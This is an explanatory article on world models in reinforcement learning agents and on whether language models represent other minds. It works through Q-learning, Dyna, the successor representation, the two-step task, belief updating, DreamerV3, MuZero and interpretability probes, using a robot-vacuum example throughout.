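# World models in reinforcement learning agents, and whether language models model other minds

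## What is a world model, and what would it mean to model another mind?

A world model is a learned predictor of how an environment changes, including in response to actions. The term is used mainly in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system, called the agent, learns by trial and error which behaviour earns reward. Not all agents learn a world model. A related question is whether language models, the programs behind chatbots, represent the situations that a text describes and the beliefs and intentions of the people in it. Psychologists call the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others, and to use them to predict behaviour, theory of mind, and they were testing children for it decades before anyone tested a chatbot.

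### An agent and its environment

Take a robot vacuum cleaner in a flat. The robot is the agent. The flat is the environment, including the furniture, the dirt and the people who live there. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, gives the standard elements of the problem, which look like this for the robot:

- The state is how things stand at one moment: where the robot is, how full its battery is, where the dirt lies, which doors are open.
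- An action is something the robot can do next, such as driving forward, turning or docking.
- The reward is a number that scores the immediate result. A designer might give 1 point for each patch of dirt and take away 50 for a battery that dies in the hallway.
- The policy is the rule by which the agent chooses an action from what it has observed.
- The transition function, written P(s′ | s, a), gives the probability of each next state s′, given the current state s and the action a. On bare floor, "forward" almost always moves the robot forward. On a thick rug the wheels might slip one time in five.
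- The value of a state or an action is the total future reward the agent can expect from it.

The action with the highest immediate reward often does not have the highest value. Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, writes value, the expected total reward, as E[Σ γᵗ rₜ], where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Suppose γ is 0.9. Three moves down a clean hallway earn the robot nothing, and the fourth, in a filthy kitchen, earns 10. At the start of the hallway, that future reward is worth 0.9³ × 10, or about 7.3. Cleaning up a crumb beside the robot earns 1 right now. If the robot has time for only one of the two, going to the kitchen has more value, even though the crumb gives more immediate reward.

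The textbook also lists a model of the environment as an optional element. A model-based agent uses the model's predictions to plan or to generate practice experience. A model-free agent learns values or a policy from experience without a separate predictor.

The robot also never observes the whole state, because its camera covers only part of one room. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) describes the usual approach, in which the agent assigns a probability to each possible state of the hidden part of the world and updates these probabilities in two steps. It first uses the transition function to account for its latest action. It then raises the probabilities of states that made the new observation likely and lowers the rest. If the robot gives even odds that the kitchen door is shut, and a bump at the doorway is nine times as likely with the door shut as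 with it open, then after a bump the probability that the door is shut is 90%. Engineers call this set of probabilities a belief state. The term refers to the robot's own estimates of the world, not to what the people in the flat believe.

### Three things called a world model

Oh finds that the literature uses the term "world model" inconsistently, and in October 2026 Zhu still called its meaning "surprisingly ambiguous". Much of the confusion comes from using one name for three different things.

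In reinforcement learning, a world model is a predictor of what actions will do. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, trace this use of the term to an early design by Jürgen Schmidhuber, in which a controller had an extra module that learned to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, made the idea popular again by splitting an agent into a large network that learned a model of the environment and a small controller that used the model to learn the task. Under Zidan and colleagues' narrow definition, a world model consists of a learned transition function and a reward predictor. Feeding the model's predictions back into it produces an imagined rollout, which is a sequence of states and rewards that never happened. A robot can use these rollouts to compare two routes to the kitchen without driving either.

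Researchers who study the insides of neural networks often use "world model" in a more modest sense, to mean an internal representation of the world's current state. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) defines this sense using the example of a robot vacuum. A camera, α, captures the real living room, w, and the network's first layers, f, turn the image into internal numbers. A person could describe the same room with a simple function, φ, that marks the robot's position on a floor plan. The network has a world model in this sense if some simple function, g, recovers the floor plan from the internal numbers, so that g(f(α(w))) = φ(w). Li and colleagues deliberately leave the effects of actions out of this definition.

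They add conditions to keep the definition from being trivial. The representation must be "learned", meaning that no equally simple function could have read it off the raw input. If the camera hung from the ceiling, so that its image was already a floor plan, finding the robot's position inside the network would show very little. The representation must also be "emergent", meaning that the designers did not simply train the network to output it. And it should be causal, meaning that it affects what the network does.

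The third is a model that an observer reconstructs from an agent's behaviour. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) give an agent either-or goals and record which option it pursues, without looking inside it. A competent agent pursues the option more likely to succeed, so each choice gives information about the environment's probabilities. With enough choices, an observer can estimate the transition function.

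Evidence for one of these is not automatically evidence for another. A floor plan with a dot on it shows where a robot is, but not what will happen when the robot drives onto the rug. Good predictions also don't require a compact picture of the state. Li and colleagues point out that a program could predict every board position in tic-tac-toe from a lookup table of move sequences, and they see no use in calling that a model of the game.

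Reconstructing a model from behaviour has its own limits. Richens and colleagues state that their proof shows that the agent's policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. Looser methods prove less, because an observer can attribute a set of beliefs and preferences even to an agent that acts at random. Richens and colleagues avoid this problem by recovering the environment's true dynamics rather than the agent's supposed beliefs about them. Reconstruction can also miss knowledge that inspecting the agent's internals might find, because an agent that has learned its environment well but plans badly will choose badly.

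From here on, "world model" on its own means the predictor. An internal record of the current situation is a state representation.

### Language models, and two ways to look inside them

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes the process. Software cuts the text into tokens, which can be words or fragments; one common scheme splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". Each token becomes a list of numbers. Each layer of the network revises these lists using the surrounding text, and a final step turns the result into probabilities for the next token. Training adjusts the network to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions and produce answers that human raters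 prefer.

Nearly all of these models are transformers, a network design from 2017. A network's activations are the numbers it computes while processing an input. A transformer's attention heads move information between the activations at different positions in the text. For each position, a head gives weights to that position and the earlier ones, then adds a weighted mix of their contents to the current one. This is how an earlier "baseball" can remove the animal meaning from a later "bat".

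*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a small mechanism that researchers have worked out in full. In the sequence A B C A B, the expected next token is C. One attention head copies information about each token into the position after it, so the position holding C also contains information about B. When the second B arrives, another head finds the position with that information, and C becomes the likely continuation. Each component adds its output to a running total, so researchers can measure, delete or replace a single contribution.

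A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that predicts a property from a model's activations. To look for a character's belief, a researcher runs many stories through the model, records the activations at some layer, labels each story by what the character believes, and trains the probe to predict those labels from the activations. If the probe labels new stories correctly, the activations contain information that correlates with the belief.

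A probe may be detecting something other than the belief itself. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe that identifies the grammatical category of words with 85% accuracy but may only be detecting which word it is. As one safeguard, Barez and colleagues recommend training the same probe on random labels and subtracting that score from the original. If the probe scored 80% on random labels, the difference would be only 5 points. A low score doesn't prove that the information is absent either, since it may be present in a form too complex for the probe to detect.

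A probe also cannot show that the network uses the information it decodes. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) gives a clear example from image networks that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count accurately from the parts of the network that correspond to the objects, but changing those activations no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, probes recovered little, but changing the activations flipped the answer.

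Testing whether a model uses information requires a causal intervention, in which researchers change the activations and check whether the output changes as the hypothesis predicts. They can delete information that a probe has found, to test whether the behaviour depends on it. They can also copy activations from one run into another, a technique called patching. Suppose a model reads one story in which a character saw an object move and another in which she did not. If copying a few activations from one run into the other changes where the model predicts she will look, those activations carry information that affects the answer. Probes and interventions work better together. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), deleting features that both the probe and the model used flipped the model's output far more often than deleting the same number of features that only the probe used.

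Interventions can mislead too. If a deletion changes nothing, that may only mean that the network has a second route to the same answer. Edited activations may also be unlike anything the network produces by itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with a geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the normal activations fill a disc of radius r. Combining the horizontal coordinate of the rightmost point with the vertical coordinate of the topmost point gives a point r√2 from the centre, outside the disc. An edit that lands there may activate pathways that are normally dormant, and the output may change as the hypothesis predicted but for the wrong reason. Grant and colleagues found that three widely used methods produced activations outside the natural range. They stress that this is often harmless, because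 later layers may ignore the difference, but experimenters seldom check whether it is.

### Sally, Anne and the marble

Leslie (1994) credits the term "theory of mind" to Premack and Woodruff, who used it in 1978 for the ability to predict and explain behaviour in terms of mental states. The best-known test of this ability comes from *Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?* (Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith, 1985), which adapted a puppet play that Wimmer and Perner published in 1983.

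Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. When Sally comes back, where will she look for her marble?

The right answer is the basket, because Sally did not see Anne move the marble. This is a false-belief task, in which the right answer depends on a character's mistaken belief rather than the facts. The mistaken belief makes the test informative, because if Sally had seen the move, a child could have passed by ignoring her and pointing to the marble.

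Leslie says children pass the task at about age 4. The Transmitter's article *1985 paper on the theory of mind* describes the ability as still developing between 3 and 5. In the 1985 study, autistic children systematically failed the task while children with Down syndrome passed, so the failures were hard to attribute to general learning difficulties.

### Beliefs as a hidden part of the environment

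Nobody can see, hear or feel a mental state, which Leslie (2000) calls the fundamental problem of theory of mind. In reinforcement learning terms, Sally's belief is a hidden part of the state.

To predict what people will do, a world model needs to represent what they believe. Suppose two rooms are physically identical, with the marble in the box and Sally at the door, but in only one of them did she watch through a window as the marble was moved from the basket where she left it. She will walk to the box in that room and to the basket in the other. A transition function defined only over marbles, boxes and bodies has to make the same prediction for both rooms, so it will be wrong about at least one. Including Sally's beliefs in the state lets the model distinguish the rooms. The robot vacuum has the same problem with its owner, who will walk through a dark hallway without looking down if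 she thinks the robot is in its dock. If the robot predicts where she is but not where she thinks it is, she could step on it.

The distinctions between kinds of world model therefore also apply to models of minds. A system might predict what Sally will do in different circumstances, hold an internal record of what she now believes, or merely behave in a way that an observer could describe as understanding her beliefs. The same problem arises with probes. In stories where every character is right about everything, a probe for "where Sally thinks the marble is" and a probe for "where the marble is" would have identical labels, so we could not use their scores to distinguish them.

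An early case of a network representing something about a mind dates from 2017, when Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. They found a single neuron that tracked whether the review was positive or negative. The network wrote negative text when they fixed the neuron at zero and positive text when they fixed it at one. Li and colleagues treat the neuron as a model of the writer's state of mind. The network received only characters, and the writer's mood was a hidden cause of which characters came next. The neuron is a very limited model of a mind, since it is a single number for how pleased the writer is and can't represent a belief that could be false.

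## How do model-free and model-based agents learn differently?

A model-free agent and a model-based agent can behave identically until their environment changes. Suppose a robot vacuum starts every trip at a junction. Going left takes it to the kitchen, where it has always collected dirt worth 10 points. Going right takes it to the bedroom, where it has always collected dirt worth 5. Then the owner starts sweeping the kitchen herself, and the reward for going left drops to 0. How soon the robot switches to going right depends on what it has stored.

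### Q-learning

Q-learning is a model-free method that Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989. The agent keeps a table with one number, Q(s, a), for every state s and action a, which is its current estimate of the value of taking that action in that state. After each step it corrects one entry. In modern notation, the rule that Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, set out is:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max_b Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a) ]

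- r is the reward the agent has just received, and s′ is the state it has reached.
- max_b Q(s′, b) is the value of the best action b available in s′, going by the agent's own current estimates. As before, γ makes later rewards count for less.
- The whole bracket is the prediction error. It compares what the step now appears to be worth with what the table held before.
- α, the learning rate, is the fraction of that error that the agent corrects.

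The rule has no term for the probability of reaching s′. The robot learns that going left is worth 10, but it keeps no record that left leads to the kitchen.

If each trip is a single action that ends in a room, there is no future value to add. With α set to 0.1, the first trip to the clean kitchen changes the value of left from 10 to 10 + 0.1 × (0 − 10) = 9. Further trips bring it to 8.1, 7.29, 6.56, 5.90, 5.31 and 4.78. The value first falls below 5 on the seventh trip, so a robot that always takes the higher-valued action turns right on the eighth. A learning rate of 0.5 would cut the seven trips to two, but a single day when the kitchen happened to be clean would then halve the estimate.

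The delay grows with distance from the reward. If the route has two steps, from the junction to a corridor and from the corridor to the kitchen, the missing reward first lowers the value of the corridor. The value of going left at the junction then falls toward the corridor's value a little on each trip. With α still 0.1 and no discounting, the delay is 17 unrewarded trips.

Watkins and Dayan proved that the table converges to the correct values with probability 1 if rewards are bounded, every action is tried infinitely often in every state, and the learning rates shrink so that their sum is infinite but the sum of their squares is finite. A constant rate of 0.1 violates the last condition. This matters little in a flat where the owner may change her habits, because a robot whose learning rate had shrunk almost to zero would hardly adjust its values in response to the clean kitchen.

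### Planning with a known transition function

A model-based agent can store the transition function P and the immediate rewards R, and work out the values from them. Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, give the standard equation:

V*(s) = max_a [ R(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) V*(s′) ]

V*(s) is the value of state s to an agent that acts as well as possible from then on. For each action, the agent adds the immediate reward to the discounted value of the states it might reach, weighted by their probabilities, and it keeps the highest total. If the kitchen door jammed on one trip in five and the robot got nothing on those trips, going left would be worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. Because V* appears on both sides of the equation, the agent can start with rough values and apply the equation to every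 state repeatedly until the values barely change. This procedure is called value iteration.

If the owner tells this robot that the kitchen's reward is now 0, one entry in R changes. The robot recalculates, gets 0 for left and 5 for right, and turns right on its next trip, as it would even if there were an extra corridor.

This comparison depends on the owner telling the robot about the change. If a model-based robot had to discover the change itself, and its estimate of the kitchen's reward moved by a tenth per visit, it would also need seven visits, but they could start anywhere. If the owner put the robot down in the kitchen seven times, its choice at the junction would change even if it never set out from the junction. With Q-learning, those visits would not change the robot's value for going left at the junction, which updates only when it goes left from there.

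Planning with a model takes more computation. Each sweep of value iteration covers every state and action, whereas Q-learning updates only the most recent state-action pair. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) uses this difference to explain why learning from samples scales to larger problems. Planning also depends on the model being right. Watkins and Dayan warn that acting as if the current model were accurate hurts performance early in learning, when the agent has seen little.

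### Dyna: learning from real and simulated steps

Sutton, in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, described a way to combine the two methods, which he called Dyna. In the version based on Q-learning, the agent repeats this loop:

1. Take a real step and observe the reward and the next state.
2. Apply the Q-learning update.
3. Record the outcome in the world model.
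4. Pick a state and an action, look up the predicted reward and next state in the model, and apply the same update as if the step had happened. Do this k times.

Suppose the robot's model stores the latest reward from each room. After one visit to the clean kitchen, every simulated trip to the left also gives a reward of 0. If the robot runs ten simulated trips after each real one, half of them to the left, the value of left falls to 5.31 after the first real trip and its simulations, and below 5 on the second real trip. Dyna's simulated trips have replaced five of the seven wasted real ones. At the junction, the robot still only looks up two numbers.

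Sutton tested the idea in a 6-by-9 maze with a reward only at the goal, using a version of Dyna that stores its policy separately from its values. With 100 simulated steps per real step, the agent generally found the shortest path by its fourth trip. An agent with no simulated steps improved much more slowly. Halfway through its second trip, it had learned only the last move before the goal, while the agent with simulated steps had worked out good moves across much of the maze.

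Sutton also changed the maze partway through, this time with ten simulated steps per real one. When he blocked the short path and opened a longer one, the Q-learning version of Dyna found the longer path after about 800 steps. When he instead opened a shortcut and left the old path alone, the same agent never found it, because nothing it experienced contradicted its model. The robot would have a similar problem if the bedroom became filthy while the kitchen still gave a reward of 10. To address this, Sutton added a bonus of ε√n to the reward in each update, where n is the number of steps since the agent last tried that action for real and ε sets the size of the bonus. The agent with the bonus found the shortcut, but it earned slightly less reward while the maze stayed the same because it kept checking old options.

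### The successor representation

An agent can also store something between a bare value and a full model. The successor representation, which Russek and colleagues credit to Peter Dayan, is a table of how often the agent expects to visit each state in future:

M(s, s′) = E[ Σ γᵗ 1(sₜ = s′) ]

The term 1(sₜ = s′) equals 1 if the agent is in state s′ at step t and 0 otherwise, so M(s, s′) is a discounted count of future visits to s′ for an agent that starts in s and follows its current policy. The agent separately learns w(s′), the reward it gets in each state. The value of a state is then a single weighted sum:

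V(s) = Σ_s′ M(s, s′) w(s′)

The agent can keep the same counts for each action. Suppose a separate corridor leads from the junction to each room, and future rewards are not discounted. If the robot goes left, it expects to visit the left corridor once, the kitchen once and the bedroom never. The kitchen gives 10 points and the corridor gives none, so going left is worth 1 × 10 = 10. When the robot learns that the kitchen now gives 0 points, the value becomes 1 × 0 = 0 and the robot turns right at once, as the planner did.

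Suppose we put the dirt back, shut the kitchen door, and carry the robot to the end of the left corridor, where it bumps into the door until it learns that the corridor leads nowhere. A planner changes one transition in its model, recalculates, and turns right at the junction. The robot with the successor representation corrects its counts for the corridor, but its counts for left at the junction still include one visit to the kitchen, so it still values left at 1 × 10 and goes left.

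The robot learns the counts with an update of the same form as Q-learning's, with visits in place of rewards. The update changes the counts for an action only when the robot takes that action. Each trip left from the junction moves the expected number of kitchen visits a tenth of the way towards the corridor's corrected figure of 0, so the robot needs seven trips again.

Russek and colleagues found the same pattern in simulated mazes based on Edward Tolman's experiments with rats. Once their agent had learned about a new reward, it took the shortest route there without further practice. But when it had learned about a barrier only from the square beside it, the agent still headed for the barrier from the maze's starting position under every parameter setting.

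Experimenters can test people for the same weakness. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes a design in which participants learn two sequences of three images, each leading to a different reward. They then see only the later parts of the sequences, with either the rewards or the final images swapped, and choose between the two starting images. Both swaps reverse which starting image is better, but the stored counts stay correct only when the rewards are swapped. According to *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction*, people have difficulty adjusting to changed transitions. This fits the idea that people store something like these counts, although few people are as rigid as the simulated agent would be.

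### The two-step task

*Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) reports the best-known attempt to measure both kinds of learning in people. Seventeen volunteers each played 201 rounds. In each round, a volunteer first chose between two symbols. One led to screen A 70% of the time and screen B 30% of the time, and the other had the reverse odds. On the screen that appeared, the volunteer chose between two more symbols, each with its own chance of paying money. Those chances drifted slowly between 25% and 75%, so the volunteers had to keep learning.

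The informative rounds were those in which an unlikely transition led to a reward. If the robot goes left, slips, ends up in the bedroom and finds a lot of dirt, a simple model-free agent becomes more likely to go left again, because going left was rewarded. A planner becomes more likely to go right, because right is the usual way to the bedroom. If the bedroom's estimated value rises by 1 point, the planner's value for going left rises by 0.3 and its value for going right rises by 0.7.

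The volunteers did some of both. A reward made them more likely to repeat their first choice, as model-free learning predicts, but the effect also depended on whether the transition had been a common one, as planning predicts. Daw and colleagues then fitted a mixture of the two kinds of value to each person's choices:

Q = w Q_model-based + (1 − w) Q_model-free

The median weight w was 0.39, which left 61% for the model-free values. Brain scans also showed a mix of the two. Daw and colleagues found that activity in the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain that researchers had associated with model-free prediction errors, reflected model-based predictions as well. The model-based part of the signal was stronger in people whose choices relied more on the model.

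Later work has undermined this reading, partly because behavior that looks like planning may not be planning. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) showed in simulations that model-free strategies can produce behavior that looks model-based under certain conditions. For example, an agent might learn the habit "after a reward in the bedroom, go right" without predicting where going right leads.

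Some choices that look like habit may come from planning with a wrong model. In *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, Hare and Feher da Silva (2020) gave participants more detailed instructions and found mainly model-based choices, with little or no simple model-free influence. *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?* explains that an earlier version of their experiment had produced results that fitted neither kind of learning, so they suspected that people had misunderstood the task and rewrote the instructions as a story with physical causes. Their simulations showed that someone who plans with a wrong model can appear to use a mixture of model-based and model-free learning. For example, a person who takes one unlikely transition as a sign that the routes have changed will repeat the first choice after a reward, just as a model-free learner would.

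The mixture formula can mislead even when it fits well. In *The choice-wide behavioral association study*, Kastner, Yokota and colleagues (2026) reanalysed a large set of two-step data in which people with more compulsive and intrusive thoughts had seemed to plan less. These people more often abandoned a first choice just after it had led to a reward by the common route, which neither kind of learning would lead them to do. The researchers simulated players who differed in this habit but not in planning. When they fitted the usual mixture, 86% of the simulated datasets showed a significant but false link between the habit and weaker planning.

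Results also vary between experiments. *Goal-directed behavior and hippocampal activity predict real-life impact of drinking intentions in alcohol use disorder* (2025) again reported a mixture, while *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions* (2025) found no evidence of model-based planning in patients or healthy controls. The task's design may explain part of the variation. *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* points out that the original task gave people little incentive to plan. The task does show that many people use some knowledge of the transitions. But the 61% comes from the fitted formula, and it doesn't establish that people have a separate model-free system that accounts for 61% of their behavior.

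### Why the line is blurred

Artificial agents are easier to classify because engineers can read their code, but many still fall between the two types. Watkins and Dayan described "more of a continuum". A Q-learning agent that remembers its past steps can repeat the updates on them without acting again. If it does this often enough, its values approach those that a planner would calculate from the same data. For example, if a robot remembers 100 kitchen trips worth 10 and one worth 0, enough repetition will bring its value for going left to about 9.9, the same value a planner would get by averaging its records. The memory works as a model and, like a model, can be out of date. Deep Q-networks, which replace the table of values with a neural network, also learn from remembered steps, a technique called experience replay (Bista, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning*), but researchers still call them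 model-free.

Dyna is model-based by the definition used here, because it generates practice experience from a learned predictor, but it chooses at the junction by looking up stored values, as Q-learning does. The successor representation has no predictor of the next step, but Russek and colleagues say that learning it is "arguably not really model-free", because the counts are a long-run model of transitions. A world model can also omit most of the environment. The game-playing system MuZero plans with a learned neural model that predicts only quantities relevant to planning, as Zidan and colleagues note in their survey *World Models*.

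Knowing whether an agent is called model-free or model-based is therefore of little help in predicting how it will cope with a particular change. In the flat, it is more useful to know whether the robot has stored the value of turning left, the rooms it expects to visit, or the effect of each move. If the kitchen is clean, only the robot that stored the value of turning left will fail to cope. If a door is shut, the robot that stored the rooms it expects to visit will fail too.

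## How does an agent learn a model of its environment and correct it?

A robot vacuum pushes a door, and its sensor then reads "closed". The robot can use this reading to update both its estimate of the state, which includes the probability that this door is open right now, and its world model, which includes how often a push opens a closed door.

### Revising the state estimate

Suppose the robot starts with a probability of 0.5 that the door is open. A push opens a closed door with probability 0.7 and leaves an open door open. After the push, and before the robot checks the result, the probability that the door is open is:

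0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85

The sensor is right 80% of the time. A reading of "closed" can come about in two ways. Either the door is open and the sensor is wrong, which has probability 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.17, or the door is closed and the sensor is right, which has probability 0.15 × 0.8 = 0.12. The probability that the door is open is therefore:

0.17 / (0.17 + 0.12) ≈ 0.59

The door is still more likely to be open than closed, because a push usually works and the sensor is often wrong. If the sensor were right 95% of the time, the same reading would lower the estimated probability that the door is open to 0.23.

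Zhu writes the two steps in general form, with h for the history of observations and actions, and o for the latest observation:

- Prediction: p(sₜ | hₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) = Σ p(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) p(sₜ₋₁ | hₜ₋₁), summed over the possible previous states
- Correction: p(sₜ | hₜ) ∝ p(oₜ | sₜ) p(sₜ | hₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

The next round starts from the corrected estimate. If the robot pushes again, the predicted probability rises from 0.59 to 0.88, and a reading of "open" would then raise it to 0.97. The 0.7 chance that a push works and the sensor's 80% accuracy stay the same.

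### Revising the model

The simplest way to get the 0.7 is to count how often pushing has worked. The robot has pushed ten closed doors, and seven opened. If the next push fails, the count becomes 7 in 11, or about 0.64. The next time the robot pushes a door that has even odds of already being open, it will predict a 0.82 chance that the door is open afterward, instead of 0.85. If the owner then shuts that door, the robot's estimate of whether it is open will be out of date, but the count will still apply to the next door.

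Counting is harder when the robot can't be sure what happened. In the example, the door may have been open all along (probability 0.10), the push may have opened it (0.07), or the push may have failed (0.12). Given the reading, these cases have probabilities of about 34%, 24% and 41%. The robot can add 0.24 of a success and 0.41 of a failure to its count, which gives 7.24 successes out of 10.66, or 0.68. This one doubtful reading changes the model less than a certain failure would. Repeating the calculation over all the records is a standard way to find the model that makes those records most probable. Zhu lists this goal, called maximum likelihood, among the classical approaches for systems whose state the agent only partly observes.

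### How neural networks do both

A robot with a camera can train a neural network to predict the outcome from the image and the action. It can't just count outcomes for each image, because no two images are exactly alike. A common penalty for each prediction is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the actual outcome. If the network gave "open" a probability of 0.7, the penalty is 0.36 when the door opens and 1.20 when it stays shut. If the door opens on seven of ten similar pushes, the average penalty is lowest when the prediction is 0.7, so training leads to the same answer as counting.

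Each failure adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that training sets, so that the network predicts "open" with a slightly lower probability. Unlike a change to one count, this adjustment also affects predictions for other doors, which saves time if the doors are alike but causes errors if they are not.

A recurrent network holds its state estimate in its activations, as a list of numbers that it carries from one step to the next and revises with each action and observation. This list is called a latent state, and it is a compact summary from which the network makes its predictions. Training the network revises the model itself. Zhu cautions against confusing the latent state with the true state of the environment. When the agent sees only part of the world, the latent state may work more like the set of probabilities in the door example, and its parts need not correspond to things a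 person would name.

### DreamerV3

Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, describe an agent that combines these parts. The agent is DreamerV3, and its world model is a recurrent state-space model. The latent state has two parts: a memory, hₜ, and a description of the present moment, zₜ, which the network samples at random from a set of probabilities. At each step, the model does the following:

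1. It updates the memory from the previous latent state and the latest action: hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁).
2. It predicts the present moment before seeing it: ẑₜ ~ p(ẑₜ | hₜ). This corresponds to the 0.85.
3. An encoder takes in the new image, xₜ, and gives corrected probabilities: zₜ ~ q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ). This corresponds to the 0.59.
4. From hₜ and zₜ, other networks reconstruct the image, predict the reward and predict whether the episode will continue.

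No part of the program applies the formula for the door, and nobody assigns a number in zₜ to doors. Training has to produce a useful prediction and a useful correction, and it does so by minimising three losses:

L = L_pred + L_dyn + 0.1 × L_rep

L_pred is the penalty for errors in step 4. The other two both measure how far the encoder's probabilities, q, are from the earlier prediction, p, using a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For the door, it is:

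0.59 × ln(0.59 / 0.85) + 0.41 × ln(0.41 / 0.15) ≈ 0.20

The difference between the model's prediction and the encoder's output would be zero if seeing the image had changed nothing. L_dyn adjusts the prediction to agree with the encoder, so the model learns how the world changes. L_rep adjusts the encoder to agree with the prediction, which discourages it from recording unpredictable details.

L_rep has a low weight because too much of this pressure could make the encoder ignore the image and always give the same output, which would be perfectly predictable but useless. As a further safeguard, Hafner and colleagues switch off both agreement losses whenever the divergence is below 1. If the door were the only source of disagreement, its divergence of 0.20 would cause no adjustment, and training would concentrate on predicting the image, the reward and the end of the episode.

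The agent learns its policy on imagined rollouts. Each rollout starts from a latent state in the agent's stored experience, and a network called the actor chooses an action. The model then runs steps 1 and 2 and predicts the reward. There is no image to correct the prediction ẑₜ, so it takes the place of zₜ, and the loop continues for 16 steps. A second network, the critic, estimates the value of the rewards after that. This estimate matters a great deal because the discount factor γ is 0.997, so if rewards arrived at a steady rate, 95% of their discounted total would fall after the sixteenth step. Training makes an action more likely if the rollout went better than the critic had estimated, and less likely if it went worse. In the real environment, the agent samples its actions from the actor without looking ahead.

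The DreamerV3 paper appeared in *Nature* in April 2025. Its main result was that a single configuration matched or beat specialised methods on most of eight sets of tasks, which together contained more than 150 tasks. DreamerV3 was also the first program to learn to collect diamonds in *Minecraft* without human examples or a sequence of easier lessons. Getting a diamond requires finding or making 12 items in order, with few rewards along the way. DreamerV3 found one in every run within 100 million steps, or about 100 days of game time, whereas an experienced player needs about 20 minutes. The researchers had made the task somewhat easier by speeding up block breaking.

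In tests of different training signals, DreamerV3's performance depended mostly on learning to reconstruct its inputs, and less on learning to predict rewards and values.

### MuZero and value equivalence

MuZero, introduced by Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, learns a model without reconstructing observations. The model consists of three functions. The first turns the observations so far into a hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and an action and returns the next hidden state and a reward. The third takes a hidden state and returns a policy and a value. To choose a move, MuZero uses Monte Carlo tree search, which runs these functions along many possible sequences of moves and explores the promising ones further.

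To train the model, the program takes a stretch of real play, feeds the actual moves into the model for five steps, and adds up three errors at each step:

- the difference between the predicted and the actual reward
- the difference between the predicted value and the value that the agent later calculated from the result of the game or from subsequent rewards
- the difference between the predicted policy and the moves that the tree search favoured

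No term in MuZero's training loss compares the hidden state with the next board position, so the transition, as Rawat puts it, "has no explicit target". Schrittwieser and colleagues chose this design because a model that doesn't have to reconstruct the board has far less to learn. MuZero wasn't given the rules of Go, chess or shogi, but it matched the superhuman play of its predecessor AlphaZero, which had them. It also set a new record on 57 Atari games, which DreamerV3 later beat with a fraction of the computing power.

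A model is value-equivalent if planning with it gives the same values as planning in the real environment. If two bedrooms are equally dirty and equally far away, a cleaning robot's value-equivalent model could treat them as the same room and leave out the wallpaper in both. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) proves that, under a modest smoothness assumption, minimising a variant of MuZero's loss also minimises an error in value equivalence.

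The proof applies to the policy that gathered the training data, and the model can be much less accurate for other policies. In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues trained 80 MuZero agents on two simple control tasks and the game Breakout, then compared the rewards the models predicted with the true ones. The errors grew as the policy being evaluated differed more from the one that had collected the data. This limits how much planning can improve on the agent's current policy. MuZero partly avoids the problem because its search favours actions to which its policy already gives a high probability, and the model is more accurate for those actions.

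A second weakness is that the model may leave out anything its training targets don't require. If the owner buys a cat and wants the robot to stay away from the cat's bed, a model that learned only from rewards for dirt may contain no information about the bed. The robot would have to learn about it from new experience, even if its camera had recorded the bed every day.

### Predicting representations instead of images

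A model can also learn about more than reward without reconstructing its observations. In a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which Yann LeCun proposed, an encoder turns each observation into a list of numbers, and the model predicts the next list instead of the next image. *Sensor-Driven World Models for Embodied Intelligence*, a survey, explains that this avoids having to predict noise. If there is a tree outside the window, a model that reconstructs images is penalized for every leaf it puts in the wrong place, while a JEPA can represent the tree and ignore the leaves.

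Without reconstruction, however, nothing forces the encoder to retain information. Zhu describes the extreme case, in which the encoder gives the same output, c, for every observation, so predicting c is always correct but gives no information about the world. Designers can prevent this in several ways. A system called LeWorldModel, for example, adds a penalty that pushes the encoder's outputs towards a bell-shaped spread in every direction, which rules out a constant output.

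Even if the encoder does not collapse completely, it may lose information the agent needs because that information is hard to predict. A cat's path across the floor is about as unpredictable as the leaves, but the robot needs to know where the cat is. A representation can have low prediction error without being what Zhu calls control-sufficient, which means that an agent with only the representation can perform as well as one with the full history.

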